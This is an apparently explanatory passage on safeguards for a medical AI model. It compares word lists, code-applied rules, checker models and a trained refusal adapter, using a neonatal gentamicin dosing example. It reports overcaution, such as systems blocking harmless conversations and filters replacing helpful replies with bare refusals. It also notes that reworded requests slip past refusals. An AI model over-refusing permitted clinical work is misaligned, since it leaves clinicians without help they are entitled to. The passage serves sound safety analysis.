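Word lists also can't account for context, negation or misspelling. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*, which used word lists to analyse crisis chats, acknowledges this limitation. Trained refusals have a similar weakness. Researchers have found that a current open medical model refuses less reliably when users reword their requests.

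Aletheia's screen has another gap, because it checks only what the clinician types. Walusimbi and colleagues describe no check on the model's reply. If a clinician enters a newborn's symptoms and test results without mentioning a dose, the screen will let them through, and the model could include a gentamicin dose among its treatment options.

#### Letting a model read and code decide

A developer can avoid relying on fixed wording by having a model extract facts from the text and code apply the rules to those facts. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, did this for mental-health chatbots. Two trainee clinical psychologists decided on four rules for the chatbot's replies, one of which forbids giving a dose for any drug the reply names. A general model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers 15 questions about the conversation, a text match answers a sixteenth,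 and code determines the verdict from the answers. The researchers checked the rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of answers, whereas there are too many ways of asking about a dose to check them all.

The system blocked 22 of 50 harmless conversations, whereas the same Llama model blocked four when it judged the replies directly, mainly because the code defaults to the worst case whenever the model can't determine a fact. Revising the rules and questions later raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16% on 500 prompts designed to test over-refusal. Lyu and colleagues could trace most of the increase to the reworded questions, because the new rules alone changed only one of the 500 outcomes. This shows the value of rules that people can inspect, but the system still depends on the model, since a new model or a reworded question can change the facts that the rules use.

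#### Cases that aren't on the list

A fixed list also misses unusual patients who need a specialist. Suppose a newborn has signs of a blood infection and has stopped passing urine, and the clinician asks for the likely diagnosis. That request isn't in one of the five refused classes, so the model answers, and it may suggest gentamicin even though the newborn's kidneys are failing. Developers could add a rule for this combination, but only if they anticipated it. A confidence threshold might catch some of the other cases, though Aletheia's probabilities are poorly calibrated, especially for critical conditions.

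*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train separate models that check a prescription against the patient's details. For example, 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with kidney disease or on warfarin. On drugs that weren't in the training data, the best checkers missed about 2% to 4% of unsafe prescriptions and flagged 7% to 12% of safe ones. Checkers trained without the patient's details were 12 to 20 percentage points less accurate than matching ones trained with them.

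Here the adapter is in a second model, the checker, so a hospital can replace the model that answers without retraining the checker. But the patients were synthetic, described in a tidy table of 20 fields, and false alarms remained a problem on real records. The checkers also need a proposed prescription to evaluate, so they wouldn't detect an unusual diagnosis.

### One request, three designs

The gentamicin question shows what each design fails to cover. The adapter in this comparison is hypothetical, trained to defer on dosing questions and to answer ordinary clinical ones.

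With only the adapter, the model would probably decline to state a dose, direct the clinician to the ward's dosing chart or a paediatrician, and list the information they will need, such as the baby's age in days and kidney function. It might also recognise "how many mg of gent for this baby?" as the same question, even if those words never appeared in training. But it could still write a dose on some runs or for some wordings, and the hospital could find these failures only by testing. It might also defer on harmless notes that mention gentamicin. It would refer the newborn who has stopped passing urine only if the training carried over to cases like that.

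With code only, the original question triggers the rule, so the model never runs and the clinician gets no dose, however often they ask. The shorter version gets through if the lists don't include "how many mg" or "gent", and then nothing else stops the model from answering. The model can also give a dose that nobody asked for, and it handles the newborn with failing kidneys like any other case.

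With both in place, the code stops the original question, and the adapter may catch the shorter version, the volunteered dose and the unusual case. The remaining errors are anything that gets past both and the false refusals from each.

The numbers in this example are invented because none of these studies compares the three designs on one medical model. Suppose the adapter fails on 5% of dosing requests and wrongly defers on 3% of ordinary notes, while the code misses 20% of those requests and wrongly refuses 1% of those notes.

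| | Dosing requests answered, per 1,000 | Ordinary notes refused or deferred, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 50 | 30 |
| Code only | 200 | 10 |
| Both, unrelated failures | 10 | about 40 |
| Both, failures overlap fully | 50 | 30 |

With full overlap, every request that defeats the adapter also gets past the code, so the code prevents no wrong doses. This can happen with real filters. In the MedHarm tests, Li and colleagues put OpenAI's moderation filter, a trained classifier, not a word list, in front of several models. The filter blocked 46% of the harmful requests and cut unsafe replies from OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, from 61.8% to 34.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of requests with or without the filter, so the filter seems to have blocked mainly requests that Llama already handled safely. As with Llama Guard, the filter also replaced many helpful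 replies with bare refusals, and Llama's score for safe helpfulness fell by nearly half, to 50.8%.

A hospital that uses both should therefore test them together, especially on requests the adapter gets wrong. It can limit the loss of helpful replies by writing a handover message for each class of request the code refuses. For the gentamicin question, the message could point to the dosing chart and give the paediatrician's number. The code can't tailor the message to the baby as the adapter might, but a clinician can check its full wording in advance.
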